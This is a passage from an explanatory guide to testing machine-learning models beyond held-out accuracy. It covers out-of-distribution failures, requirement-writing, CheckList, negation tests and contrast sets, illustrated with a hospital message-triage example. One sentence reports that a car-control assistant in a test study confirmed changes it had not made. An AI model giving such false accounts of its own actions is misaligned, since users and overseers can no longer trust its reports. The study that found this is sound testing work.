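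If the hospital has three designs that score 80%, 88% and 95%, the held-out scores are probably some guide to how the designs would rank elsewhere. They are very little help in ranking ten copies that all score about 95%.

### Cases where the line slopes down

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that earlier studies missed inverse relations between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) performance because of the models they chose to plot. They went back to the tissue images with ten networks that differed only in their seed. They retrained only the last layer of each network, using ten new seeds and between one and ten passes over the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers.

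Within nearly all ten networks, the classifiers with higher held-out accuracy did worse at the new hospital. The differences in held-out accuracy were small, and the pattern was hard to see. It became obvious when the researchers added classifiers trained to rely on different features from one another. Some of these had lower held-out accuracy and did better at the new hospital.

The researchers then plotted all ten networks together, using only the classifiers trained for ten passes. The downward slopes disappeared, leaving a vertical strip like the ones Wenzel and colleagues had reported. The ten networks differed in overall accuracy at the new hospital, and fixing the amount of training had removed most of the variation that produced the slopes.

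Teney and colleagues found inverse relations in four of five further datasets. One of the four, Waterbirds, is an artificial dataset whose makers paired birds with backgrounds and reversed the pairing in the test data. In another, models sort real research abstracts into 172 subjects, and the training and test abstracts come from different periods.

Teney and colleagues suggest that the cause is a shortcut that misleads in the new domain, as the sending time could for the hospital. Choosing models by held-out score then favours those that rely on the shortcut most. A study that keeps only the models with the best held-out scores can't detect this, because it has discarded the lower-scoring models it would need for comparison. Teney and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how common such cases are, but their results show that a team needs to check whether accuracy in the new domain rises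 with held-out accuracy.

### How OODSelect finds hidden inverse relations

Even when models with higher held-out accuracy do better on a new domain overall, the overall trend can also hide a part of the domain where they do worse. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called OODSelect to look for such parts.

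1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the training domains, and record each one's held-out accuracy.
2. Run every model on every labelled example from the new domain. Record the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each example, entering 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. Choose how many examples to select, S, and give each example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1. A model's accuracy on the selection is the weighted average of its row.
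4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the following quantity as small as possible:

   corr(A, Aₛ) + λ(S − Σ sⱼ)²

Here A lists the models' held-out accuracies and Aₛ their accuracies on the selection, both on the probit scale. The second term keeps the total weight close to S, and λ sets how strictly. The next step is to keep the examples whose weights end up near 1 and recompute the correlation on models that the search did not use.

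The researchers repeated this for many values of S. For each domain, the table gives the largest selection with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The last column is the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models.

| New domain | Examples | Correlation, all examples | Largest inverse selection | Correlation, selection | Rank correlation, selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
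| Chest X-rays, new hospital system | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Toxic online comments, other groups | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue images, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Tissue images, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Wildlife photographs, new location | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
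| Everyday objects, new collection | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Objects drawn as sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

For choosing a model, the rank correlation matters more. It is weakly positive for tissue hospital 5 and for the sketches, so on those selections the held-out score is a poor guide to the order of the models, though the order isn't reversed. Salaudeen and colleagues write that rank correlations leave their conclusions unchanged, which is fair for the X-rays and the comments but too strong for the hospital 5 and sketch selections. The order largely reverses on a smaller selection of 15,000 images from hospital 5, where the rank correlation is −0.71.

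The percentages are also easy to misread, because accuracy on a selection is an average and a minority of its examples can produce the downward slope. Suppose a selection contains 70 of the hospital's messages. Better models do worse on 10 of them, and all models get the other 60 right. Better models then have lower accuracy on the whole selection, even though they do worse on only 10 messages. In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6–75% of the new data. The correlations don't establish that, because they describe a tendency across many models and the selections can include many examples on which the models hardly differ.

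### Chance, difficulty and wrong labels

A search over 71,433 X-rays could find a downward slope in pure noise. Such a slope should disappear on models that the search never used, and the correlations in the table come from such models. Some were closely related to the models used in the search, so the researchers also ran the search on some families of network and tested it on others. The inverse relation weakened on the X-rays but remained. Random selections of 55,000 X-rays gave a correlation of 0.84, but this is a weaker check because any search should beat a random draw.

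The researchers held out models but not examples. Nobody can yet tell whether a new X-ray belongs with the selected ones. The records contain only hints. For example, one category of pleural condition (a problem in the lining of the lungs) applied to 68% of the selected X-rays, compared with 61% of the full set.

The search could also just be collecting hard examples. To check, the researchers selected the examples that the most models got wrong. The correlation on those examples was usually near zero, but not always. It was −0.44 for the 7,500 hardest X-rays, compared with −0.98 for the 7,500 that OODSelect picked, so difficulty may explain part of the effect but not most of it.

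Wrong labels are harder to rule out. If a diseased lung is labelled healthy, a better model is more likely to spot the disease and be marked wrong. This would produce a downward slope on unused models too. Selecting the most-missed examples catches mislabelled images that nearly every model reads correctly, but not those that only the better models read correctly.

Some evidence counts against this explanation. The researchers also tested general vision-language models, which they had not trained on any of these datasets. The models with higher accuracy on the original domain also did better on the selected images, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00. If most of the labels were wrong, these correlations should have been lower. But these models may have seen the images before, so the most direct check would be for radiologists to relabel a sample of the selected X-rays.

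Wrong labels in the training data can cause a real inverse relation between held-out accuracy and accuracy outside the training domain. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that this can happen when models memorise the wrong labels and the inputs contain many irrelevant features, and that more data can make it worse.

There is good evidence of a large hidden inverse relation in the X-rays and the comments, and weaker evidence elsewhere. Salaudeen and colleagues write in their conference abstract that the rising line "can be" an artefact of averaging, and the evidence supports that wording.

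### When to rely on the held-out score

A team can reasonably use held-out accuracy to choose between models when all of the following hold.

- The candidates' held-out scores differ by more than sampling error and by more than retrained copies of one design usually do.
- Someone has tested a range of similar models in the new domain, or one very like it, and the order held. The range should include models with lower held-out scores, such as earlier stages of training.
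- The order also held within the groups where mistakes cost the most.
- Nobody knows of a feature, like the sending time, whose connection with the right answer changes between the domains.
- Average accuracy is the property that the team cares about.

If one of these conditions fails, the team needs a validation set built to test that gap. The hypothetical hospital fails only on sending time, so it should test urgent messages sent by day, regardless of what other studies have found about accuracy on the line.

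The condition about earlier tests requires judging which domains are alike. Miller and colleagues think that if one change of domain produces a line, similar changes probably will too. But in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) found that doing well on one out-of-domain set did not reliably go with doing well on another, once they had removed the effect of held-out accuracy. They fine-tuned language models to judge whether one sentence implies another. The largest OPT model scored 96.1% on held-out pairs, 86.0% on one out-of-domain set and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. They used only 128 training examples and a single type of task, so results may be more consistent on other tasks.

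Properties other than accuracy need their own tests. Wenzel and colleagues found that calibration, the match between a model's predicted probabilities and how often it is right, carried over to new domains less well than any other measure they studied. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared how well 56 image models detected inputs unlike their training data. Detection improved as held-out accuracy rose to about 76%, then tended to get worse as accuracy rose further.

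Even a perfect ranking doesn't show that the top model is good enough to use. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) tested fake-news detectors on topics absent from their training data, using F1, a score that falls when a detector misses fake articles or flags real ones. The best detector's F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.81, and a simpler one's from 0.98 to 0.70. The detector with the higher held-out score was still the better one on the new topics, but its alarm threshold was unusable there without adjustment. The hospital therefore has to decide what share of urgent messages a model must catch, then test its chosen model on messages from the second hospital.

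## Writing down what a good model should do

The hospital has to decide what share of urgent messages a model must catch, because nobody can work this out from the data. It has to make similar decisions about, for example, ambiguous messages and patients who write in at unusual hours. A tester can use these decisions once someone has written them down as requirements.

### Contracts

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call a requirement of this kind a contract. They argue that trusting a model always means trusting it to do something in particular, so anyone discussing trust has to say what that is. Overall accuracy is one possible contract among many. They imagine two models that are each right on 50% of cases in a task with two possible answers. One guesses at random. The other is right more often on some kinds of case than on others,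 and users who know which kinds can tell when to rely on it. Only the second model can keep a contract to be right on the kinds of case it handles better.

A contract also depends on context, so "classifies medical samples correctly" is incomplete until it says which samples.

D'Amour and colleagues adopted the idea and tied it to stress tests, which must be able to show that the contract is false. "The model labels at least 97% of urgent daytime messages as urgent" meets this condition, because a tester can collect such messages and count how many the model labels urgent. "The model should be robust" does not, because no particular output contradicts it.

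Deciding how to use a model takes more than knowing that it keeps a contract. In the procedure in *Trust in AI* (2022), users state a contract, gather evidence about the model's behaviour and estimate how likely the model is to keep the contract. They then weigh the estimates for several contracts against the consequences of failure to decide how closely a person should supervise the model.

### Incidents, guidelines and planned use

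Past failures are an easy source of requirements. One skin-cancer model relied on doctors' ink marks, so anyone building a similar model can require that removing the ink from a photograph does not change the diagnosis. But this approach covers only the failures that somebody has noticed.

Published guidelines cover more topics in less detail. The European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI list seven key requirements, including transparency, fairness, and technical robustness and safety. Jacovi and colleagues recommend these guidelines as a source of contracts and list documents and methods that could help check the requirements. For reliability, they suggest tests on slightly altered inputs, but for "fallback plan and general safety" they list neither a document nor a method. To apply a guideline on avoiding unfair bias, the hospital still has to decide which groups to compare and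 how large a difference is acceptable. Guidelines are therefore most useful as a checklist of topics.

Some requirements depend on the model's intended use. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, gives the example of an assistant meant to answer questions about configuring a clinical research platform. If a user asks it which treatment to choose, it should decline, even if its answer would be correct. In a tool built to advise doctors, declining the same question could be a failure.

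Zhou also counts it as an error when an answer leaves out a critical fact that a competent expert would consider necessary for the task. An expert has to list those facts before anyone can test for such omissions.

### The kidney-injury study

Other requirements depend on knowing how the data were produced. In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues studied the prediction of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function common among hospital patients. An earlier team had built a model that uses a patient's records to estimate, every six hours, the risk of kidney injury in the next 48 hours. It predicted 55.8% of all episodes and 90.2% of those associated with dialysis. The data covered 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

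Doctors diagnose kidney injury by comparing a patient's current and past levels of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood. For most patients, staff measure creatinine in the morning, as part of a broad routine set of blood tests. When a patient needs closer watching, they often take extra samples at other times and order a smaller set of tests. This leaves a pattern in the records:

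| Time of day | Creatinine measurements | Kidney injury, all records | Kidney injury, records with a creatinine measurement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Midnight–6 a.m. | 332,743 | 2.2% | 6.2% |
| 6 a.m.–noon | 320,068 | 2.2% | 5.4% |
| Noon–6 p.m. | 89,379 | 2.3% | 8.8% |
| 6 p.m.–midnight | 67,765 | 2.4% | 9.2% |

Kidney injury is about equally common at all hours, but an evening creatinine test is a sign that staff are worried. A model could use the time of the test to raise its risk estimate without using the result. That would work as long as staff kept the same routine, but could fail at a hospital that orders tests differently.

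The records give the time of each test but not the reason for it, so someone had to know about the morning routine to think of checking whether the model relied on it.

The researchers trained 15 versions of the model, using three types of network and five random seeds for each. They then altered the test records in two ways:

1. They shifted each patient's whole history by a fixed number of hours, so that a morning test appeared to have taken place in the afternoon, for example.
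2. They made the same shift and also removed all blood tests except a basic set of seven that includes creatinine. This hid whether staff had ordered the broad routine set or the smaller one.

If the models relied only on the patient's physiology, neither the shift nor the removal of tests should have affected their predictions much, but both changes lowered the scores and widened the differences between models. The score, which measures how well a model finds true cases without raising false alarms, was around 35 out of 100 for these models. The gap between the best and worst models was 1.14 to 1.22 points on unaltered records, depending on the time of day, and grew to 1.64 to 1.96 points when both changes were made.

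These changes in the average are modest, but they could matter to individual patients. The researchers compared two networks that differed only in their random seed. When early-morning records appeared to come from the evening and lacked the extra blood tests, each network changed its decision at about 2,100 of some 333,000 time points. About 1,700 of each network's changes were from "at risk" to "not at risk". Only 646 of these withdrawn warnings were the same in both networks, so the seed largely determined which patients lost a warning.

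The researchers note that kidney function varies over the day and that the tests they removed contain real information about the patient, so even an ideal model might change some of its predictions. A requirement that no prediction may change would therefore be too strict. Physiology explains the difference between the two networks less well, since both learned from the same patients.

Removing the time from the inputs, the obvious remedy, may not work because a model can infer the time from other items in the records. The researchers tried this in a preliminary experiment. The new model scored 36.8 on ordinary test data, slightly above the best of the 15, but an extra output trained to read the time of day from the model's internal state was right in 85% of cases. The invented hospital could likewise delete the sending time and still get a model that reacts to "I've been up all night".

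Whether any of this is a fault depends on where people will use the model. A ward might accept a model that relies on its testing routine if that routine is unlikely to change, but a company that wants to sell the model to fifty hospitals should not.

### Asking experts

A short survey can be enough when the requirements have a simple form. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) built models that predict whether a man treated for prostate cancer will be alive ten years later. They asked five clinicians how an increase in each patient feature would affect the chance of survival, with everything else unchanged. They kept the features most clinicians agreed on and discussed these with their main clinical collaborator. The nine resulting requirements were that predicted survival must not rise with age, the number and severity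 of other illnesses, any of four measures of how far the cancer has spread, the level of the protein PSA in the blood, or either of two grades that describe the cancer cells.

To check a requirement, they set the feature to a value v for every test patient and averaged the predictions:

P(v) = (1/n) Σ f(v, zᵢ)

where f is the model, n the number of patients and zᵢ the other features of patient i. The model violates the requirement if P(v) goes up anywhere as v increases. This is a fairly lenient check, because an average can fall steadily while the predictions for some patients rise.

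A model trained on 68,345 patients still violated some of the clinicians' nine requirements. Its predicted survival went up and down as tumour stage, PSA or one of the cell grades increased. The researchers then trained a second model that had to obey all nine. Both models scored 0.77, on the same scale as the X-ray models described earlier, so the held-out score gave no reason to prefer the second. When the researchers imposed constraints that contradicted the clinicians, performance fell, which is some evidence that the clinicians' rules were right.

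Experts find it harder to judge a model from its individual predictions. Six clinicians each looked at 36 patients. For every patient, they saw two charts, one from each model, of the features that had most influenced its prediction, and chose the better chart. The more the two models' explanations differed, the more likely the clinicians were to choose the model that obeyed the rules (p = 0.031). Each patient went to only one clinician, so the experiment didn't measure agreement between clinicians.

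The survey could find only rules about whether survival rises or falls with a given feature, so the kidney researchers could not have learned about morning blood tests from a survey like it. Finding requirements that nobody has thought to ask about takes longer conversations.

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe how they hold such conversations. They work at Forum AI, a company that builds evaluations based on expert judgement, so they have a commercial interest in showing that experts are needed. Their process has four steps:

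1. Senior practitioners look at the same AI outputs and explain what they think of them. Interviewers don't ask only for general principles. They also ask what the expert noticed, what the output compares badly or well with, and what change to it would alter the verdict.
2. A small group turns the transcripts into draft standards. Each standard has a rating scale and a space for the rater's reasons.
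3. Other experts apply the standards to new outputs without seeing each other's ratings.
4. A senior expert settles each disputed rating. If raters keep disagreeing about one standard, the team rewrites it.

They first applied the process to AI answers about the news. Among other things, the experts had to say when an answer is politically neutral, and they ended up with a flowchart that starts from the type of question. If a user asks for the case for a policy, making that case counts as neutral and refusing counts as a failure, so a single rule such as "present both sides" would have got these requests wrong. If a user asks whether the government should adopt the policy, the answer has to present the sides in a balanced way.

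By the end, two experts working separately agreed fairly well about neutrality (0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Rewriting standards after reading outputs risks criteria drift, in which people's idea of a good output changes as they grade.

All this takes a lot of time. Goldfarb and colleagues spent several hundred hours on interviews across several fields. Vallon and colleagues needed only a survey and some follow-up discussion, but they say they studied only one disease partly because collecting reliable knowledge from clinicians takes time. They suggest building a shared library of accepted clinical rules so that other teams don't have to start from scratch.

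### Rubrics

If the output is a label, a requirement can state which label is right. Free text has too many acceptable versions, so experts often write a rubric, a list of things that a good or bad answer would contain. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models handle medical conversations. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each item consists of a criterion, a positive or negative point value, and a record of whether the response met the criterion. The criteria include factual accuracy and whether the response directs the patient to get help when necessary.

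Suppose the invented hospital adds a language model that drafts replies to patients, and one patient writes on a Saturday: "I've run out of insulin and the pharmacy is closed until Monday." A nurse might write this rubric:

| Criterion | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Tells the patient how to get insulin today | +5 |
| Asks whether the patient feels unwell | +3 |
| Says that the patient can wait until Monday | −6 |

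A grader can answer each item with yes or no. "Shows good clinical judgement" would be a poor criterion, because each grader would have to decide what good judgement is.

Adding up points can hide a dangerous answer. A reply that gives the number of the out-of-hours pharmacy, asks about symptoms and then says that Monday would also be fine earns 5 + 3 − 6 = 2 points. An empty reply earns zero, so the dangerous reply scores higher even though a patient who waits until Monday could die. The hospital should take the third criterion out of the sum and fail any reply that meets it.

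### The Model Spec and a single task

AI companies also write down how their models should behave in general, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announced a version organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The revision also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI says it stresses values because models increasingly face situations that their instructions don't address.

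Values alone would be hard to test, and the Model Spec has long contained more specific material. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), written in March about the previous version, describes hard rules that apply whatever a user or developer wants, and defaults that apply until someone asks for something else. It also describes lists of considerations to weigh in grey areas, and short examples that usually pair a good response with a bad one. OpenAI also released test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible.

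The hospital could not take its requirements from such a document. "Care" includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected, but that doesn't determine whether "my chest feels tight" is urgent. The Model Spec lets developers direct their own applications within OpenAI's limits, so the hospital has to decide this itself. Its requirements can also be much more exact, because they cover one task, two labels and known groups of patients.

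OpenAI argues that even a capable model needs a written description of how it should behave. It accepts that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in fields like mathematics, where success is objective, but argues that intelligence can't settle which trade-offs to make when people disagree about values. It also argues that people need a written target to debate and change. Its staff found that they could often agree once they had written a trade-off down precisely enough to make the disagreement concrete.

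Examples help with this if they are hard enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't teach a reader or a model what to do in difficult cases. For the hospital, "I think I'm having a heart attack" would be too easy, because every sensible policy would classify it as urgent. "My chest feels tight" can help someone choose between policies, because sensible policies could classify it differently.

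### Four requirements for the hospital

The hospital might write down the following requirements.

| Requirement | Where it comes from | What would violate it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changing only the sending time does not change the label, unless the message refers to the time | Knowing that daytime emergencies come in by telephone | An urgent night message that becomes routine when its timestamp says 11 a.m. |
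| At the second hospital, the model labels at least 97% of urgent messages as urgent, counted separately for day and night | Planned use | A rate of 99% by night and 80% by day |
| Adding a symptom from the doctors' list of danger signs never changes a label from urgent to routine | Doctors | A message that becomes routine when the patient adds "and I can't catch my breath" |
| If a message could be urgent or routine depending on facts it doesn't contain, the model labels it urgent | A decision by the hospital's management | "My chest feels tight" labelled routine |

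The exception in the first row addresses the same problem as the caveat about kidney function. The message "The pharmacy closes at six and I have no insulin left" may be routine at ten in the morning but urgent at half past five. Without the exception, the test would penalise a model for interpreting the message correctly.

The hospital has to choose the 97% in the second row by weighing missed emergencies against the false alarms that a higher target would probably cause, because medicine doesn't dictate a figure. The requirement applies to day and night separately because an overall rate could hide a failure during the day, when fewer urgent messages may arrive.

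People may reasonably disagree about the fourth requirement. A cardiologist may support it because a missed heart attack is far worse than a wasted phone call. The nurse who makes the calls may object that if a hundred such messages arrive each day and five are real emergencies, the other 95 calls delay help for patients whose messages were clearly urgent. The two could agree on every medical fact and still disagree about the requirement, because the answer depends on how many nurses are on duty and who should bear the risk. A third label, such as "call back within two hours", might satisfy both.

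Goldfarb and colleagues expect some disagreements of this kind to remain, and refer those to a larger group of experts, with a majority vote if that group can't agree. A vote gives the tester a label to use, but it doesn't show that the minority was wrong. The hospital should record who made the decision and why, so staff can reopen it if, for example, the number of nurses changes.

### What experts leave out

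A nurse might say that a message is urgent when it mentions chest pain. A model that followed this rule would label "Thank you, the chest pain has gone since my operation" as urgent. The nurse wouldn't make that mistake, and so wouldn't think to warn anyone about it. Colleagues fill such gaps in a rule without noticing, but a model may not fill them.

In the prostate study, the researchers asked about every feature in turn, including those with an obvious answer. This gave them a rule no clinician would bother to tell a colleague, that a more advanced tumour doesn't improve a patient's chances, and the model trained on 68,345 patients violated it.

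Goldfarb and colleagues tested how well two AI coding agents could guess experts' standards for the quality of sources in news answers. They gave each agent a short description of the task and some examples, and had it write its own rubric. They then measured how well each rubric identified the sources that experts considered bad, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Codex's rubric scored 0.30 and Claude Code's scored 0.03. An AI judge given the experts' standards scored 0.79.

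The comparison suggests that a capable system can fail to infer a standard from examples, even if the standard seems obvious to the people who hold it. It doesn't establish that the experts' standard is better, because the experts' own categories determined what counted as a bad source, which gave the judge with the standards an advantage.

Showing experts specific outputs helps bring out these unstated rules. If the nurse sees the thank-you message with an urgent label, she will object at once, and the interviewer can ask why. Her answer, that the pain is in the past, gives the hospital a new requirement. The interviewer can then change one detail at a time, for instance by having the pain go away only an hour ago, until the nurse is no longer sure.

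It also matters whom the hospital asks. Doctors and nurses know which symptoms are dangerous, but the receptionist who answers the telephone may be the one who knows that daytime emergencies come in by phone.

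## Constructing the test inputs

The hospital has four requirements but few messages to test them with. Suppose only 20 of its 2,000 held-out messages are urgent and sent by day. A model that catches 90% of such messages, well short of the 97% target, would still catch all 20 about one time in eight. None of the 20 comes from the second hospital either, so someone has to find, alter or write more messages.

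### Sources of test inputs

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish stratified, shifted and contrastive stress tests. A stratified test scores a model separately on subgroups of existing data. A shifted test uses data from another domain, and a contrastive test compares a model's outputs on an input and on an altered copy of it. Testers can also write inputs from scratch or generate them with a language model.

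Scoring subgroups takes the least work because the labels already exist. If the model misses 15 of the 20 daytime emergencies, the hospital can reject it without writing any new messages. But this works only for situations already in the data.

Testing on data from another domain comes closest to answering the hospital's question. A week of messages from the second hospital would have the spelling, abbreviations and mix of complaints found there, though nurses would have to label them. If the model did badly, the hospital would not know why, because the patients, their wording and the timing of their messages all differ.

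Changing one detail of an input and keeping the rest the same makes it much clearer what caused a change in the model's output. It can also save labelling, since the hospital can check whether a new timestamp changes the model's label without knowing which label is right. The drawback is that someone has to think of the detail first.

Some kinds of messages are so rare that collecting enough real ones would take too long. The hospital may get only two messages a year about an overdose. A nurse can write 20 in an afternoon, but they will reflect how the nurse thinks patients write.

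A language model can produce thousands of test inputs, and most of the work is then checking them. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026), researchers generated tests for an assistant that controls car functions, then grouped the failures. A BMW specialist with seven years' experience read 20 tests from each group and judged all five types of failure realistic. In one type, the assistant confirmed changes it had not made. The specialist's judgment of the failures doesn't establish that drivers would phrase their requests the way the tests did.

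The hospital can choose a source for each requirement. The 97% target needs real messages from the second hospital, because it concerns a rate among real patients. The rules about sending times and danger signs need altered copies. For ambiguous messages like "My chest feels tight", nurses could collect real examples and write more.

### CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapts ideas from software testing into CheckList, a method for testing language models. Testers fill in a table with a row for each capability and a column for each type of test. The suggested capabilities are vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typos, names, fairness, the order of events, negation, pronouns, who did what to whom, and logic. Testers add others that matter for their task.

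The columns are three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple inputs with known right answers. For a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative, "The food is not poor" should not come out as negative.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing Cuba with Canada in a tweet to an airline.
- A directional expectation test makes a change whose effect has a known direction. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its score more positive.

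Invariance and directional tests can use unlabelled text because they check how two outputs compare. The hospital's rule about sending times is an invariance test, and its rule about danger signs is a directional test.

Templates turn one example into many. The template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" combines a list of negations ("didn't", "can't say I"), a list of positive verbs ("love", "like") and a list of things ("food", "flight"). With ten entries in each list, it would produce 1,000 sentences. The software uses a language model to suggest words for the lists. For "I really … the flight", it suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", which the tester sorts into positive and negative.

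Ribeiro and colleagues tested paid services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with BERT and RoBERTa, two research models they had trained on film reviews. The table gives the percentage of cases each one failed.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The food is not poor" | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
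| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great" | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| Changing a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Adding a negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

BERT correctly classified 91.5% of held-out film-review sentences that contained negation, and RoBERTa 93.9%. Those sentences probably contain other clues to the reviewer's opinion, so a model can often get them right without handling the negation. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the held-out scores are misleading. The evidence for this is much stronger for BERT than for RoBERTa, which failed 7.2% of "but it wasn't" sentences, close to its 6.1% error rate on the held-out sentences. RoBERTa also failed 95.4% of neutral sentences such as "This aircraft is not private", but its training data had no neutral label, so its 30.2% failure rate when other words separate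 the negation from the opinion is better evidence of a problem with negation.

Templates can also expose a bias that single examples would miss. The researchers told a reading-comprehension model, for example, that John is not a doctor and Mary is, then asked who is a doctor. When the woman was the doctor, the model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. When they swapped the names, it wrongly chose the woman 3.2% of the time. For "secretary", the bias was reversed, and the model wrongly chose the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5%.

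### Two studies of people using CheckList

The researchers then invited the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service to a session of about five hours. The team already tested the service on public benchmarks and on its own test sets, including one for negation. In the session, the team thought of about 30 tests and ran about 20 with the researchers' help. Some were new to the researchers, such as tests of hashtags that run words together ("#IHateYou") and wishes that imply a complaint ("I wish it was good").

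The team found many bugs it hadn't known about and planned to fix them. It also said that CheckList tested negation much more thoroughly than the team's own test set did. The researchers do not count the bugs, and nobody checked what five hours of the team's usual testing would have found.

A controlled study made such a comparison with eighteen people experienced in language technology, eight from industry and ten from universities. Each spent two hours testing a BERT model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Six got no further help, six got the list of capabilities, and six got both the list and the templates. All wrote only minimum functionality tests. The figures are averages per person, and a serious bug is one they rated at least 3 out of 5 for severity.

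| | No help | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Serious bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came with the list of what to test. The templates multiplied the number of examples by about 40, but the further increase in bugs was small compared with the differences between people in the same group. With six people per group, the study is too small to show whether templates help find more bugs. The results do suggest that a team with one free afternoon should start by writing the list. Participants rated their own discoveries, which could have inflated the counts, but a new rater's totals for the same bugs were nearly identical.

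### Comparable tests in 2026

Newer models still make errors with negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, paired ordinary questions with negated ones, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid would be a good answer to the second question. When models had answered the original question correctly, they gave the same answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The figure was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. The six open models tested repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

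People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, and the researchers checked the questions for grammar and meaning but not for naturalness. A model might answer "Madrid" because it treats "not" as a typo, so the result is weak evidence about how often these models would misread a patient who writes "I can't feel my foot". Wording matters in other tests too. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy depending on whether the same negation appears as a prefix, like "un-", or as the word "not".

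Current models do much better on *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google. It has 136 families of easy questions, each made up of an original and three close variants. The variants might rename a person or rearrange a picture, and the right answer may change with them. The researchers ran each question six times on 18 models. For a model that got c of the six runs right, the chance that four runs drawn from the six are all right is

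C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This is 1 for six right answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for fewer. A family's score is the product over its four questions, so one wrong answer in 24 cuts it from 1 to 1/3.

GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single attempts right and averaged 92.4% on the family score, compared with 91.2% and 63.0% for Claude Opus 5.5. These figures don't estimate how often the models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed. Visual errors, such as miscounting objects, made up 73% of the wrong answers. On text-only families, the top nine models scored between 83% and 97%.

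The failures were also uneven within families. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 failed runs, and the other three variants together accounted for 11. A tester who had written only one of those three would probably have concluded that most models could do the task. With models this good, testers need several variants of each case.

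### Contrast sets

CheckList's templates produce simple sentences. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) instead had experts make small changes to real test examples, usually so that the right answer changed. One example tests whether a model can work out which word a phrase belongs to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" describes the talks. The experts changed it to "with great urgency", which describes the demanding.

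A contrast set around an input x is a sample of inputs x′ for which d(x, x′) < ε, with their correct answers. The function d measures how different two inputs are, and ε is a small limit. No formula for d works well for language, so the experts judged which changes were small enough.

The researchers also measured consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every altered version right. Suppose an original and its altered version have different right answers, but a model gives both the same answer because it relies on a shortcut that the change doesn't affect. It can get at most one of them right, so on pairs like this its accuracy could be 50%, but its consistency would be zero.

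The researchers made contrast sets for ten datasets, and the models' scores fell by 4.6 to 25.7 points. The researchers also tested themselves on four of the datasets, using examples that someone else had altered.

| Task | Model, original | Model, altered | People, original | People, altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
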